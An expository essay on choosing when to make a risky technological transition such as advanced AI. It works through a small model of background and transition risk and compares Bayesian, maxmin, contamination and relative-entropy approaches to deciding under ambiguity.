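# Choosing when to make a risky technological transition when its risks are poorly known: robust and ambiguity-averse decision rules

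## The timing problem and a small model of it

Some technologies could either end a dangerous period in history or cause a catastrophe, depending on how well their introduction goes. A civilisation able to build one can make the transition now, at today's level of risk, or wait while researchers make it safer. Waiting is also risky, because the dangers the technology would remove, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, persist in the meantime. Most of the writing on this choice concerns advanced artificial intelligence, but the same choice arises with a geoengineering scheme that might either halt global warming or wreck the climate.

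Nobody knows the size of each danger, so the best date can't simply be found with calculus. Reasonable guesses differ by a factor of ten or more. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under this kind of ignorance, and they lead to different waiting times. A model with three parameters is enough to see why.

### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the two dangers their usual names, state risk and step risk, in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, gives the example of asteroids. Unless someone deflects them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry credits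 Bostrom with the distinction but points to an earlier mention by Nick Beckstead in 2013. Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020).

Economists have since taken up the distinction. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to AI development. State hazard accrues for every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and step hazard accrues for every unit of capability gained. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and, by itself, does not change step hazard. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a similar point about technology in general. If each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, changing the arrival date does not change the total risk.

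So delay helps only if someone uses the time to make the transition safer. The problem therefore depends on three numbers. The background hazard, h, is the yearly chance of catastrophe before the transition. The transition risk, p, is the one-off chance that the transition itself ends in catastrophe, and p0 is its value today. The risk-reduction rate, k, is the proportional rate at which preparation lowers p each year.

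### The date with the best chance of success

In 2021 Binder put the trade-off into a model that can be solved by hand. The decision-maker in it cares about one thing, the chance that civilisation survives until the transition and then comes through it. Binder's simplest case holds h constant and lets p decay exponentially. A constant hazard h leaves a chance e^(−hT) of surviving T years; at h = 0.01, for example, that is 61 percent after 50 years. The transition risk at date T is p0 e^(−kT). Multiplying the chance of lasting until T by the chance of a safe transition at T gives the success probability:

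S(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − p0 e^(−kT))

Its slope, writing p for the transition risk at date T, is

S′(T) = e^(−hT) × [(h + k)p − h]

The slope is positive while p is above h/(h + k) and negative once p is below it. The chance of success therefore peaks when p has fallen to h/(h + k), which we can call the stopping risk.

Another year of preparation lowers the transition risk p by roughly kp, but it also brings a chance h of a background catastrophe. That catastrophe is a loss only if the transition would have gone well, so the expected loss is h(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as kp > h(1 − p), or equivalently p > h/(h + k). Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, states Binder's condition as an equality between the background hazard and the proportional rate of safety improvement, where "safety" has to mean 1 − p, the chance of a safe transition. At the best date, the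 rate k is usually many times larger than h.

Solving p0 e^(−kT) = h/(h + k) for T gives the date itself:

T* = (1/k) × ln[p0(h + k)/h]

If the logarithm is zero or negative, today's risk is already at or below the stopping risk and the best date is today. The stopping risk does not depend on p0, which affects only how long preparation takes to reach it.

The reference values are h = 0.003, k = 0.06 and p0 = 0.2. The stopping risk is then 4.8 percent, and the transition risk takes 23.9 years to fall to that level from 20 percent. Waiting that long raises the probability of a successful transition from 80 percent to 88.6 percent. The remaining 11.4 percent consists of a 6.9 percent chance that a background catastrophe strikes during the wait and a 4.4 percent chance that civilisation survives the wait but fails at the transition (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding).

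The curve is rather flat near its top, and every date between 15 and 35 years gives a chance of success within one percentage point of the best. The large losses come from having the wrong parameters, since someone with the right ones could miss the best date by most of a decade and lose very little.

### Counting the years before the transition

Under Binder's objective with a constant h, a transition with any chance of success is better than never making one. This is because the chance of surviving without the transition shrinks towards zero over time, and the objective gives no weight to life before the transition.

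Suppose instead that each year before the transition is worth v, and that a successful transition is worth V, a lump sum standing for everything that comes after it. An extra year of waiting now yields v as well as the reduction in risk, so waiting pays while v + kpV is larger than h(1 − p)V. The stopping risk becomes

(h − v/V)/(h + k)

and T* changes to match, with h − v/V taking the place of h in the denominator inside the logarithm. Because the new stopping risk is lower, the wait is longer. At the reference values, if success is worth 10,000 years of present life, the best delay is 24.5 years, hardly different from before. If it is worth 1,000 years the delay is 30.7 years, and if it is worth 500 years the delay is 42.2. At 333 years or fewer the stopping risk is zero or negative and the best choice is never to make the transition. A civilisation that stays as it is can expect 1/h more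 years, which at h = 0.003 is also 333, so a prize of that size offers nothing extra.

Bostrom's formula is a case of this one. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, meaning that only the interests of people now alive count, and asks when launching superintelligence would maximise their expected remaining years of life. The background hazard is then ordinary mortality, ageing included. Bostrom sets it at m0 = 1/40 a year, for an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch mortality drops to m1 = 1/1400, about the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. Each year of life counts as one, so v = 1 and V = 1,400, and v/V is simply m1. Putting these into the extended formula, with Bostrom's r for k, gives

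t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

which is the solution in Bostrom's appendix. An annual improvement of 10 percent in safety corresponds to r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Bostrom's main finding is that people now alive should often accept a high risk of catastrophe. If the only options were to launch at once or never, launching would lengthen their expected lives at any risk below 97 percent. When waiting is possible, long waits make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves at an intermediate pace. A table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows the pattern. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best course is to launch immediately if safety does not improve or improves by 1 percent a year. At 10 percent a year the best delay is 9.4 years, at 50 percent it is 3.9 years, and at 90 percent it is 1.7 years. (Bostrom also studies a decision-maker who runs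 safety tests during the wait, where the solution is a policy that responds to the results and no longer a single date.)

In the small model, much of this haste comes from the person-affecting view. Bostrom's mortality hazard of 0.025 is about eight times the reference value of h, 0.003. If we use the reference value instead and ignore the value of the years before the transition, the best delay in the case with 50 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly improvement rises from 9.4 years to about 27.

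Discounting future years also lengthens the wait. A yearly discount rate ρ adds the same amount to the hazard and to v/V, so it cancels in the numerator of the stopping risk but remains in the denominator, which lowers the stopping risk. In Bostrom's tables, with 50 percent initial risk and 1 percent yearly improvement, raising the discount rate from zero to 3 percent changes the answer from an immediate launch to a wait of 29.1 years. If life after success is also twice as good as life before it, the answer returns to an immediate launch, and a reasonable person might make either change.

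Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider humankind as a whole and reach a more cautious conclusion. They find that a benevolent planner may prefer to forgo transformative AI altogether if no amount of preparation can eliminate the extinction risk. This result assumes what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion, and they accept that it can reverse if the utility of a moment of life has no upper bound. The small model can reproduce both results. Suppose some residual risk e remains however long the preparation lasts. Never making the transition is then best whenever (1 − e)V is smaller than v/h. A bound on utility limits how far V can exceed v, which makes that condition easier to meet. Bostrom's V is 35 times the value of 40 more years of present life, so the condition fails unless e is above 97 percent.

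### Three numbers known only within wide ranges

None of the three parameters has been measured, and the closest thing to a measurement covers only natural dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), who put humanity's natural extinction hazard below one in 870,000 a year, based on the long record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. A background hazard of even 0.001 a year would therefore have to come almost entirely from human-made dangers such as wars and engineered diseases, which have no comparable record.

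The risk-reduction rate is no better known. Gan observes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), uses a scenario in which a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36, which corresponds to a k of roughly 1. This number is fitted to judgements in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan states that the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The same example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if AI development proceeds at full speed. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the analysis at 25 percent. Bostrom's tables cover a wider range, with initial risks from 1 to 99 percent and yearly safety improvement from 0 to 99 percent, though Bostrom grants that the extremes may be unrealistic.

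Narrower ranges still make it hard to choose a delay. Let h lie between 0.001 and 0.01, k between 0.02 and 0.20, and p0 between 0.1 and 0.5. These ranges are illustrative, and neither they nor the resulting delays are forecasts about any real technology. The table gives the delay, in years, that maximizes the chance of success when one parameter moves to either end of its range and the other two stay at their reference values.

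| Parameter varied | Low end | Reference value | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background hazard h (0.001, 0.003, 0.01) | 41.7 | 23.9 | 5.6 |
| Transition risk today p0 (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) | 12.4 | 23.9 | 39.2 |
| Risk-reduction rate k (0.02, 0.06, 0.20) | 21.4 | 23.9 | 13.0 |

As expected, a more dangerous background shortens the wait and a more dangerous transition lengthens it, as the first two rows show. In the row for k, the delay rises and then falls. With h and p0 at their reference values, waiting is pointless when k is 0.012 or less, because safety improves too slowly to offset the background losses. Above that, the delay climbs to a maximum of 26.6 years at a k of about 0.035, then falls to 19.3 years at k = 0.10 and 13.0 at k = 0.20. Faster progress lowers the stopping risk, which makes it worth holding out for a safer transition, but it also shortens the time needed to reach any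 given level of safety. Bostrom's delays also rise and then fall as safety progress gets faster, for the same reason. A decision-maker who learns that safety research is more productive than expected therefore can't tell whether to wait longer or less long without knowing the starting point.

Varying all three parameters at once widens the range of best delays much further. Within the example ranges, the best delay runs from zero, at h = 0.01, k = 0.02 and p0 = 0.1, to 117.6 years, at h = 0.001, k = 0.02 and p0 = 0.5. The stopping risk also varies, from 0.5 percent to 33 percent, so a 10 percent chance of disaster could be far too high or comfortably low, depending on the parameters.

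Choosing the wrong time can greatly reduce the probability of success. If the low-hazard, high-risk values are true, waiting 117.6 years instead of making the transition immediately raises that probability from 50 percent to 85 percent. If the high-hazard, low-risk values are true, the same wait lowers it from 90 percent to 31 percent.

The form of the model is also uncertain, and ranges for h, k and p0 don't capture that uncertainty. Bostrom expects safety progress to come in a burst once researchers have the finished system to study, and then to slow down, which a constant k cannot represent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the background hazard change with the level of technology. In Gan's two papers, safety research lowers state hazard as well as step hazard, which makes waiting less risky than it is here. The small model has a single decision-maker, whereas Gan's companion paper is about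 competing laboratories whose rivalry brings the date forward. Any of these changes would alter the numbers without supplying the missing measurements, and most would add parameters that also need measuring.

### Ambiguity

Economists speak of risk when the odds are known, as at a fair roulette wheel, and of ambiguity, or Knightian or deep uncertainty, when they are not. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat the two differently. Suppose there are two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People win a prize if they draw the colour they bet on. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and would also rather bet on black from the first urn than on black from the second. These choices cannot both maximise the expected prize under a single set of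 probabilities. Preferring red from the first urn implies that red has a chance below one half in the second, and preferring black implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to one. People who choose this way are averse to ambiguity, and whether this is rational is disputed.

Choosing a date for the transition is like betting on the second urn. For any given values of h, k and p0, the model gives the exact odds of success for every date, just as a known mix of balls gives exact odds for a draw. But we have no basis for saying how likely each combination of values is. Any rule for choosing a date under these conditions needs a set of hypotheses about the parameters, a set of possible dates, and a criterion for ranking the dates across the hypotheses.

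## Averaging over the unknown parameters

The most widely taught criterion is to maximise expected value. The decision-maker gives every hypothesis a probability, calculates the success probability S(T) under each one, averages the results weighted by those probabilities, and picks the date with the highest average. Statisticians call the starting probabilities a prior and someone who decides this way a Bayesian.

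The case for this rule is unusually strong in the small model. Only success and failure count, so the average of S(T) across the hypotheses is the overall chance of success, given the decision-maker's beliefs. Risk aversion can't justify choosing a different date, because when a gamble has only two outcomes, cautious and bold people both prefer the better chance of success. Anyone who passes over the date with the highest average is accepting a lower chance of success by their own estimate, and should explain why.

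### Weighing two hypotheses

Hypotheses A and B are the two extreme cases from the example ranges. Safety improves at the same slow rate under both (k = 0.02). Under A, the background is fairly safe and the transition is dangerous (h = 0.001, p0 = 0.5), so the best delay is 117.6 years. Under B, the background is more dangerous and the transition is safer (h = 0.01, p0 = 0.1), so the best date is today.

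Waiting longer than 117.6 years lowers the chance of success under both hypotheses, so no sensible rule would allow it. Before that point, waiting raises the chance of success if A is true and lowers it if B is true. At the start, each year of waiting adds 0.95 percentage points under A and removes 0.70 points under B, so waiting is worthwhile only if the probability of A is above 0.70/1.65, or 42.4 percent.

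| Probability of A | Best delay (years) | Expected success at the best date | Expected success today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 50% | 15 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| 60% | 36 | 0.703 | 0.660 |
| 80% | 79 | 0.752 | 0.580 |

Raising the weight on A from 40 to 60 percent moves the recommended date by 36 years, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show which figure is right.

A Bayesian can use this sensitivity to argue that planners should state their probabilities, which at least lets other people dispute them. If A and B are the only possibilities, every delay up to 117.6 years is optimal for some probability of A. A planner who chooses 36 years but refuses to discuss probabilities therefore makes the same choice as someone who gives A a probability of 60 percent.

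### A fragile date and a flat average

The date is much more fragile than the expected value. With equal weights on A and B, the chance of success barely changes over the first three decades:

| Delay | Success if A is true | Success if B is true | Average at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| 15 years | 0.620 | 0.797 | 0.709 |
| 30 years | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.702 |

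Every date from today to 34 years from now gives an average within one percentage point of the best. When A has a probability of 80 percent, this range is wider, running from about 55 to 111 years from now. A planner who has settled on a prior can therefore choose the exact year within the range on practical grounds and lose almost no expected success.

The average chance of success hardly changes with the date because large changes cancel out. Waiting 30 years instead of making the transition today raises the chance of success by 20 points if A is true and lowers it by 20 points if B is true. Only one of them can be true, so the choice of date could still matter a great deal to what actually happens.

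The flatness also depends on the weights, which are in dispute. Suppose one planner gives A a probability of 40 percent and wants to go today, while a colleague gives it 60 percent and wants to wait 36 years. Under the first planner's weights, waiting 36 years lowers expected success by 5.0 points. Under the colleague's weights, going today lowers it by 4.3 points. If the right probability is 80 percent, going today lowers it by 17 points. The flat top limits the loss from small errors in the prior, but not from large ones.

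### Averaging survival curves

Uncertainty about the background hazard has a further effect, which is easy to miss. Suppose that h is either 0.001 or 0.01 with equal probability and that the other parameters are known. The average hazard is 0.0055, and it is tempting to put that number into the formula for the best date. But the chance of surviving for T years is an average of two survival curves,

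½e^(−0.001T) + ½e^(−0.01T)

and this falls more slowly than e^(−0.0055T). Over 100 years the averaged curves give a 63.6 percent chance of survival, against 57.7 percent for the average hazard. Over 500 years the figures are 30.7 percent and 6.4 percent.

To see why, imagine 1,000 civilisations, half of them facing each hazard. After a century, about 452 of the low-hazard civilisations and 184 of the high-hazard ones remain. The survivors are mostly low-hazard, so their average hazard has dropped from 0.55 percent a year to 0.36 percent. After 500 years it is 0.11 percent. Each civilisation's own hazard has stayed the same, but its survival is evidence that this hazard was low all along.

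In general, the hazard that belongs in the calculation for year T is

E[h e^(−hT)] / E[e^(−hT)]

where E stands for an average over the prior. This starts at the average of h and sinks towards the lowest value that the prior allows. Its rate of decline at any moment equals the variance of h among the survivors, so the more uncertain the hazard is, the faster it falls.

When h is the only uncertain parameter, the stopping condition keeps its old form, with this falling hazard in place of h. For p0 = 0.5 and k = 0.02, using the average hazard gives a best delay of 42 years, while averaging the survival curves gives 50. The effect takes time to build up, so at the reference values of p0 = 0.2 and k = 0.06, where the best delay is only about 15 years, the two methods differ by less than a year. A planner can set the longer delay today, without waiting to observe whether civilisation survives,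 because the planned transition takes place only if it survives until then.

### Savage's axioms

Economists usually cite a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 to explain why someone with no idea of the odds should supply some anyway. In Savage's framework, an act leads to some consequence in each possible state of the world. The theorem starts from conditions on a person's preferences between acts. One condition is completeness, which means the person can compare any two acts. Another is the sure-thing principle, Savage's axiom P2, which says that if two acts have the same consequence in some event, that shared consequence should not affect which act the person prefers.

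Savage's axioms do not mention probability, but *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) explains that anyone whose preferences satisfy them behaves as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. A planner who accepts the axioms as requirements of rationality must therefore choose a date as if using a single prior, whatever the evidence.

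Ellsberg's experiments challenge the sure-thing principle. In a version with one urn, 30 of the 90 balls are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. If both bets also pay out on yellow, the sure-thing principle requires the preference to stay the same, since both bets gain the same payoff. But many people switch to the blue bet, because "blue or yellow" covers exactly 60 balls while "red or yellow" covers an unknown number. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe ambiguity aversion as ubiquitous in the real world. This is evidence against Savage's theory as a description of behaviour, but a Bayesian can still regard the behaviour as a common mistake.

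### The case against always having a prior

Gilboa and colleagues argue that it can be more rational to violate an axiom than to invent a probability. In their example, a lecture is entitled "Cydophines and Abordites", and someone who has never seen either word has to say how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. Any number would be logically consistent, but choosing one and insisting on it seems irrational.

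Choosing 50 percent as a neutral figure does not help much, because the answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. The same problem arises with the background hazard. Suppose a planner knows only that h lies between 0.001 and 0.01 and wants to treat all the values evenly. The average hazard is 0.0055 if the planner spreads the probability evenly over h, 0.0039 if over the logarithm of h, and 0.0026 if over 1/h, the expected number of years until a catastrophe. With k and p0 at their reference values, the corresponding best delays are about 15, 20 and 27 years. All three priors seem to express ignorance, and nothing in the axioms favours one over the others.

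Savage's conditions concern only whether a person's preferences are consistent with each other. Gilboa and colleagues point out that a person can satisfy all of them while being certain that smoking is harmless, since no evidence can shift a probability that starts at zero. They think rationality also requires beliefs to be based on data and scientific reasoning. The two requirements can conflict, and Gilboa and colleagues compare this to the moral dilemma of someone who wants to give money to a beggar and to treat all equally poor people alike, but cannot do both.

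Gilboa and colleagues discuss a case close to the timing problem. A health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent deaths from one virus but cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows either probability. Some babies will probably die whatever the official decides. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to choose a prior arbitrarily and act on it. They describe two usual alternatives. The official can give up completeness and fall back on a default, such as common medical practice, or give up the sure-thing principle and use a cautious rule, such as preparing for the worst case. They admit that neither is perfectly rational, since a default invites bias towards the status quo and the sure-thing principle is very appealing. They conclude that some decisions may have no perfectly rational answer.

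Falling back on a default is especially awkward in the timing problem, where waiting looks like the status quo but carries the background hazard.

Gilboa and colleagues also object to how the states are constructed. Savage's axioms are most convincing when the states are few and natural, like the colours of the balls in one urn. In many large decisions the analyst has to construct the states. Each must specify what would happen under every option, although the decision-maker will carry out only one and never find out what the others would have led to. Suppose there are ten possible transition dates, each ending in success or failure. That makes 1,024 states, and Savage's framework requires preferences over all 2^1,024 ways of assigning success or failure to them. Each assignment is an act, but only ten of these acts are available to the decision-maker.

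A Bayesian can fairly reply that nobody has to rank the acts one at a time, because the small model generates the odds for every date from h, k and p0. But the Bayesian then has to justify the prior over h, k and p0, where the charge of arbitrariness is strongest.

### Is aversion to ambiguity rational?

Even if having a prior is sometimes irrational, it doesn't follow that ambiguity aversion is rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argued that it is not. They objected that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as turning down information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. They also argued that the "beliefs" in these theories are not beliefs in the usual sense, because the theories lack a useful account of how people should revise them. Their simpler explanation of Ellsberg's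 choices is that in ordinary life, a person who offers a bet with hidden odds may have rigged it, and people carry this sensible suspicion into laboratories, where it does not apply.

That explanation is somewhat convincing for urns but less so for the timing problem, where nobody has set the background hazard to cheat the planner and the odds really are unknown. The objection about information is more serious here, because a civilisation that waits will keep learning.

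Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that Al-Najjar and Weinstein had mistaken their own tastes for requirements of rationality. Their test was whether a decision-maker would, on reflection, feel embarrassed by the choices. Siniscalchi accepts the test but thinks some ambiguity-averse people would pass it. A theorist can combine any two, but not all three in full, of the following: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and consequentialism, which means judging the remaining choices without regard to what might have happened earlier. In Siniscalchi's view, an ambiguity-averse person who refuses free information still values the information itself. They refuse it because they worry about how they will later act on it and want to stay committed to their present plan. This makes the refusal understandable, but it gives a Bayesian no reason to become ambiguity-averse.

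In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics that theories of ambiguity aversion have failed to justify Ellsberg's choices, but argues that ambiguity still requires a departure from expected utility. Nehring argues that the proper aim is robustness, and illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager.

Suppose a religious life is worth 9 if its god exists and −1 if there is no god, while a secular life is worth −10 if that god exists and 0 if there is none. Religion is the better choice if the god has more than a 5 percent chance of existing. The evidence is so poor that both 10 percent and zero seem defensible, and a hopeful person might choose 10. Now suppose there are more than 20 rival gods, with equally poor evidence for each, and that following the wrong one is worth −11. Choosing one faith means acting as if its god had at least a 5 percent chance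 of existing. The same reasoning would support every other faith equally well, but more than 20 mutually exclusive possibilities cannot each have a 5 percent chance. Choosing a faith at random has a lower expected value than a secular life whichever god exists, and also if none does.

Nehring's example is aimed at a common defence of arbitrary priors, that a planner who must act may as well pick some reasonable prior and optimise for it. Sometimes that pick relies on a hope that the planner could not consistently extend to other, equally well-supported hypotheses. The planner in the small model may be in that position when there is no more reason to put 60 percent on A than on B. But Nehring accepts that a robust choice depends on which options are available, so removing an option that nobody would have chosen can change the decision. Many economists regard that as a sign of irrationality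 in itself.

### Priors without a credible basis

The econometrician Charles Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can support. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dominitz and Manski apply the same criticism to Bayesian methods for handling missing survey answers. These methods allow for many possible assumptions about the people who did not reply, but they require a prior over those assumptions, and Dominitz and Manski say that researchers commonly have "little credible basis to choose a prior".

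A prior over h, k and p0 is open to the same criticism, because it replaces three wide ranges with exact probabilities for every combination of values. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger, and a full prior is a much stronger assumption than a set of ranges. Without a prior, though, the ranges don't determine a single best date.

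Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, also questions how useful Savage's theorem is to a planner. If someone's preferences obey the theorem's axioms, an observer can describe their choices with a utility function and a probability distribution, but that distribution need not have any connection with the real world. A planner who wants good results needs probabilities that reflect what people know about background dangers and safety research, and the axioms cannot provide them.

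In Manski's view, a planner who finds a prior credible can use expected value, and one who does not can use a rule that avoids priors, such as maxmin or minimax regret (which limits how far a choice can fall short of the best available). Dominitz and Manski consider all of these reasonable and none more intelligent than the others. Manski thinks that once a planner has discarded the options that are worse whatever the truth is, nobody can show that one of the remaining options is optimal. In the case of A and B, this step discards only the delays longer than 117.6 years.

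This position is weaker than Nehring's because it permits a departure from expected value without requiring one. It also leaves the planner with a difficult judgement to make before applying any rule. Dominitz and Manski stress that the chosen action can vary markedly with the set of possibilities the decision-maker allows for, even when the rule stays the same.

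## Deciding which parameter values to take seriously

A planner who gives up on a single prior still has to decide which values of h, k and p0 count as possible. These values form the ambiguity set, and in the small model the choice of set often determines the answer.

To compare sets of parameter values, we must hold the decision rule fixed, and the maxmin rule is the simplest to use. For each date, the planner finds the lowest chance of success that any member of the set gives, then picks the date at which that lowest chance is highest. We call this the worst-case date.

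### Separate ranges and their corners

The easiest way to build a set of parameter values is to give each parameter its own range and include every combination, as in the example ranges. Evidence about each parameter determines the ends of its range, and nobody has to consider how the parameters are related.

The problem with such a set is that one corner combines the most pessimistic value of each parameter: h = 0.01, k = 0.02 and p0 = 0.5. At every date, success is less likely at this corner than anywhere else in the set. This corner alone therefore determines the worst-case date, which is 20.3 years.

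Hypotheses A and B each pair one high danger with one low one, so neither is at that corner. If the planner thinks that a high background hazard goes with a low transition risk, and so admits only A and B, h and p0 still reach the same extremes, but the worst-case date moves to 29.6 years.

| Delay | Success at the bad corner | Success under A | Success under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
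| 20 years | 0.544 | 0.652 | 0.764 |
| 30 years | 0.538 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| 40 years | 0.520 | 0.745 | 0.640 |

A gives the lower chance of success for the first 29.6 years, and waiting raises that chance. After that, B gives the lower chance, and further waiting reduces it. Removing the corner adds more than nine years to the delay and raises the guaranteed chance of success from 54 to 70 percent, although neither range is narrower.

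The planner needs a view on how h and p0 are correlated, but has little evidence to go on. A civilisation that handles pathogens and nuclear weapons badly would probably handle a dangerous new technology badly too, because it would have the same governments and the same rivalries. If so, high h goes with high p0, and the corner where both are high belongs back in the set. But a civilisation frightened by a series of near misses might take more care over the transition.

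A planner can also mistake a pattern in people's opinions for a pattern in the world. Someone who mainly fears people using existing weapons may hold something like B, and someone who mainly fears the new technology may hold something like A, but this doesn't show that the two dangers are negatively related. Unless the planner can name a mechanism that makes transitions safer in dangerous times, leaving out the corner seems hard to justify.

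### The span of expert opinion

Another approach is to ask experts and include every value between their lowest and highest answers. The range then depends on who is asked. Adding an expert can widen it but never narrow it, so a single outlier can set the worst-case date. In the small model, raising the top of the range for p0 from 0.5 to 0.75 moves that date from 20.3 to 40.5 years.

Part of the span may also come from how the question is worded. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. They report that framing the same question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. But wording explains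 only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about both risk and timing. A planner also cannot drop the worst forecasters, because the field has no resolved forecasts to score them on.

The span can also be too narrow. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, discuss an argument from climate science that the range of results from existing models is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty. The models share so many assumptions that their agreement adds little evidence, and further exploration would probably widen the range. Estimates from experts who have read the same few books and papers have much the same problem.

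Even agreement among experts can mislead. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, describes two central bankers, one specialising in labour markets and the other in real estate. Each thinks an interest rate rise would probably do little harm in their own field and a lot in the other's. They each put the chance of limited harm in both fields at 9 percent, so any weighted average of their estimates is also 9 percent. Hill calls this spurious unanimity, because the agreement comes from two large disagreements that cancel out.

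The same thing happens in the timing problem. A believer in A and a believer in B will both put the chance of success for a transition in 30 years at about 70 percent. If the believer in A specialises in the new technology and the believer in B in background dangers, trusting each on their own subject means taking p0 = 0.5 from the first and h = 0.01 from the second, and the chance of success falls to 54 percent. If their specialities are the other way round, it rises to 92 percent. A planner should therefore collect opinions on h, k and p0 separately, along with some indication of what each expert knows best. Hill's method lets an expert count for more on some questions than on others, which a single weight for each expert cannot do.

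### Building outwards from a reference model

A planner may have a reference model that seems roughly right but does not deserve full trust. A simple way to express this is contamination, which gives the reference model weight 1 − e and the remaining weight e to any distribution from some class of alternatives. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied how far a statistician's conclusions can move as the prior varies over the set of such mixtures. The planner has to judge the size of e, which measures doubt about the reference model.

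The planner also has to choose the class of alternatives, and this can matter more than e. For example, the best delay under the reference values is 23.9 years. With e at 20 percent, the worst-case date falls only slightly, to 23.2 years, if the alternatives are all the combinations in the example ranges. If they are only A and B, it rises to 29.6 years, the same as if the planner had discarded the reference model.

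A very broad class can be useless in a different way. If it includes a world in which every transition fails, the worst case multiplies the reference model's chance of success by 0.8 at every date, so the best date stays at 23.9 years. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) limits the alternatives to distributions with a single peak. A planner needs some restriction of this kind and a reason for choosing it.

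Relative entropy gives a different way to measure closeness to the reference model. If the reference gives probability p_i to outcome i and an alternative gives it q_i, the relative entropy of the alternative is

R(q, p) = Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

R is zero when the alternative and reference distributions match, and it grows as data from the alternative become easier to tell apart from data from the reference. The ambiguity set contains every distribution whose R is no larger than a chosen radius.

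Small radii can have large effects. Suppose the reference gives A and B equal weight, so that the best delay is 15 years. A radius of 0.01 lets the weight on A vary between about 43 and 57 percent, which is enough to move the worst-case date to 29.6 years. Every larger radius gives the same date.

For a hazard rate, the calculation takes a convenient form. Barnett, Brock and colleagues, in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, use relative entropy as a penalty instead of fixing a radius, but their formula serves for either purpose. Multiplying a hazard h by a factor g costs

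h × (1 − g + g ln g)

per year. Raising the hazard from 0.003 to 0.01 costs 0.0050 a year, while lowering it to 0.001 costs 0.0009. An entropy set therefore reaches the bottom of the example range much sooner than the top, so its shape is quite unlike a pair of limits that someone has picked by hand.

Relative entropy has two serious defects as a measure of what is possible. First, it is infinite for any alternative that gives positive probability to something the reference model rules out. If preparation always helps under the reference model, no finite radius will include an alternative in which it might not. Second, *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) shows that when the reference model is moderately heavy-tailed, as a lognormal distribution is, either the worst case is infinitely pessimistic or the set of alternatives excludes plausible ones with fatter tails. The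 small model avoids the infinite pessimism because a chance of success can't fall below zero, but a planner who puts a heavy-tailed distribution on V, the value of success, could still face it.

An analyst can also combine ranges with entropy sets. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2020) starts with a family of models that differ in their parameters and adds unstructured models that are statistically close to the family. For the timing problem, the ranges for h, k and p0 would form the family. The added models would cover a hazard that drifts or safety progress that comes in bursts.

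### Sets ranked by confidence

All these methods draw a single boundary between the values they include and those they exclude. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) replaces it with nested sets. The wider the set, the less precise the beliefs it represents and the more confidence the decision-maker has in them. In Hill's example, data on a reactor part give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.0002 to 0.0005 for its probability of failure, and a 99 percent interval of 0.00005 to 0.00065. Higher stakes call for a wider set. An engineer might use the 99.9 percent interval for a nuclear plant and the 95 percent interval for the same part in a smelting plant, where a failure would do less harm.

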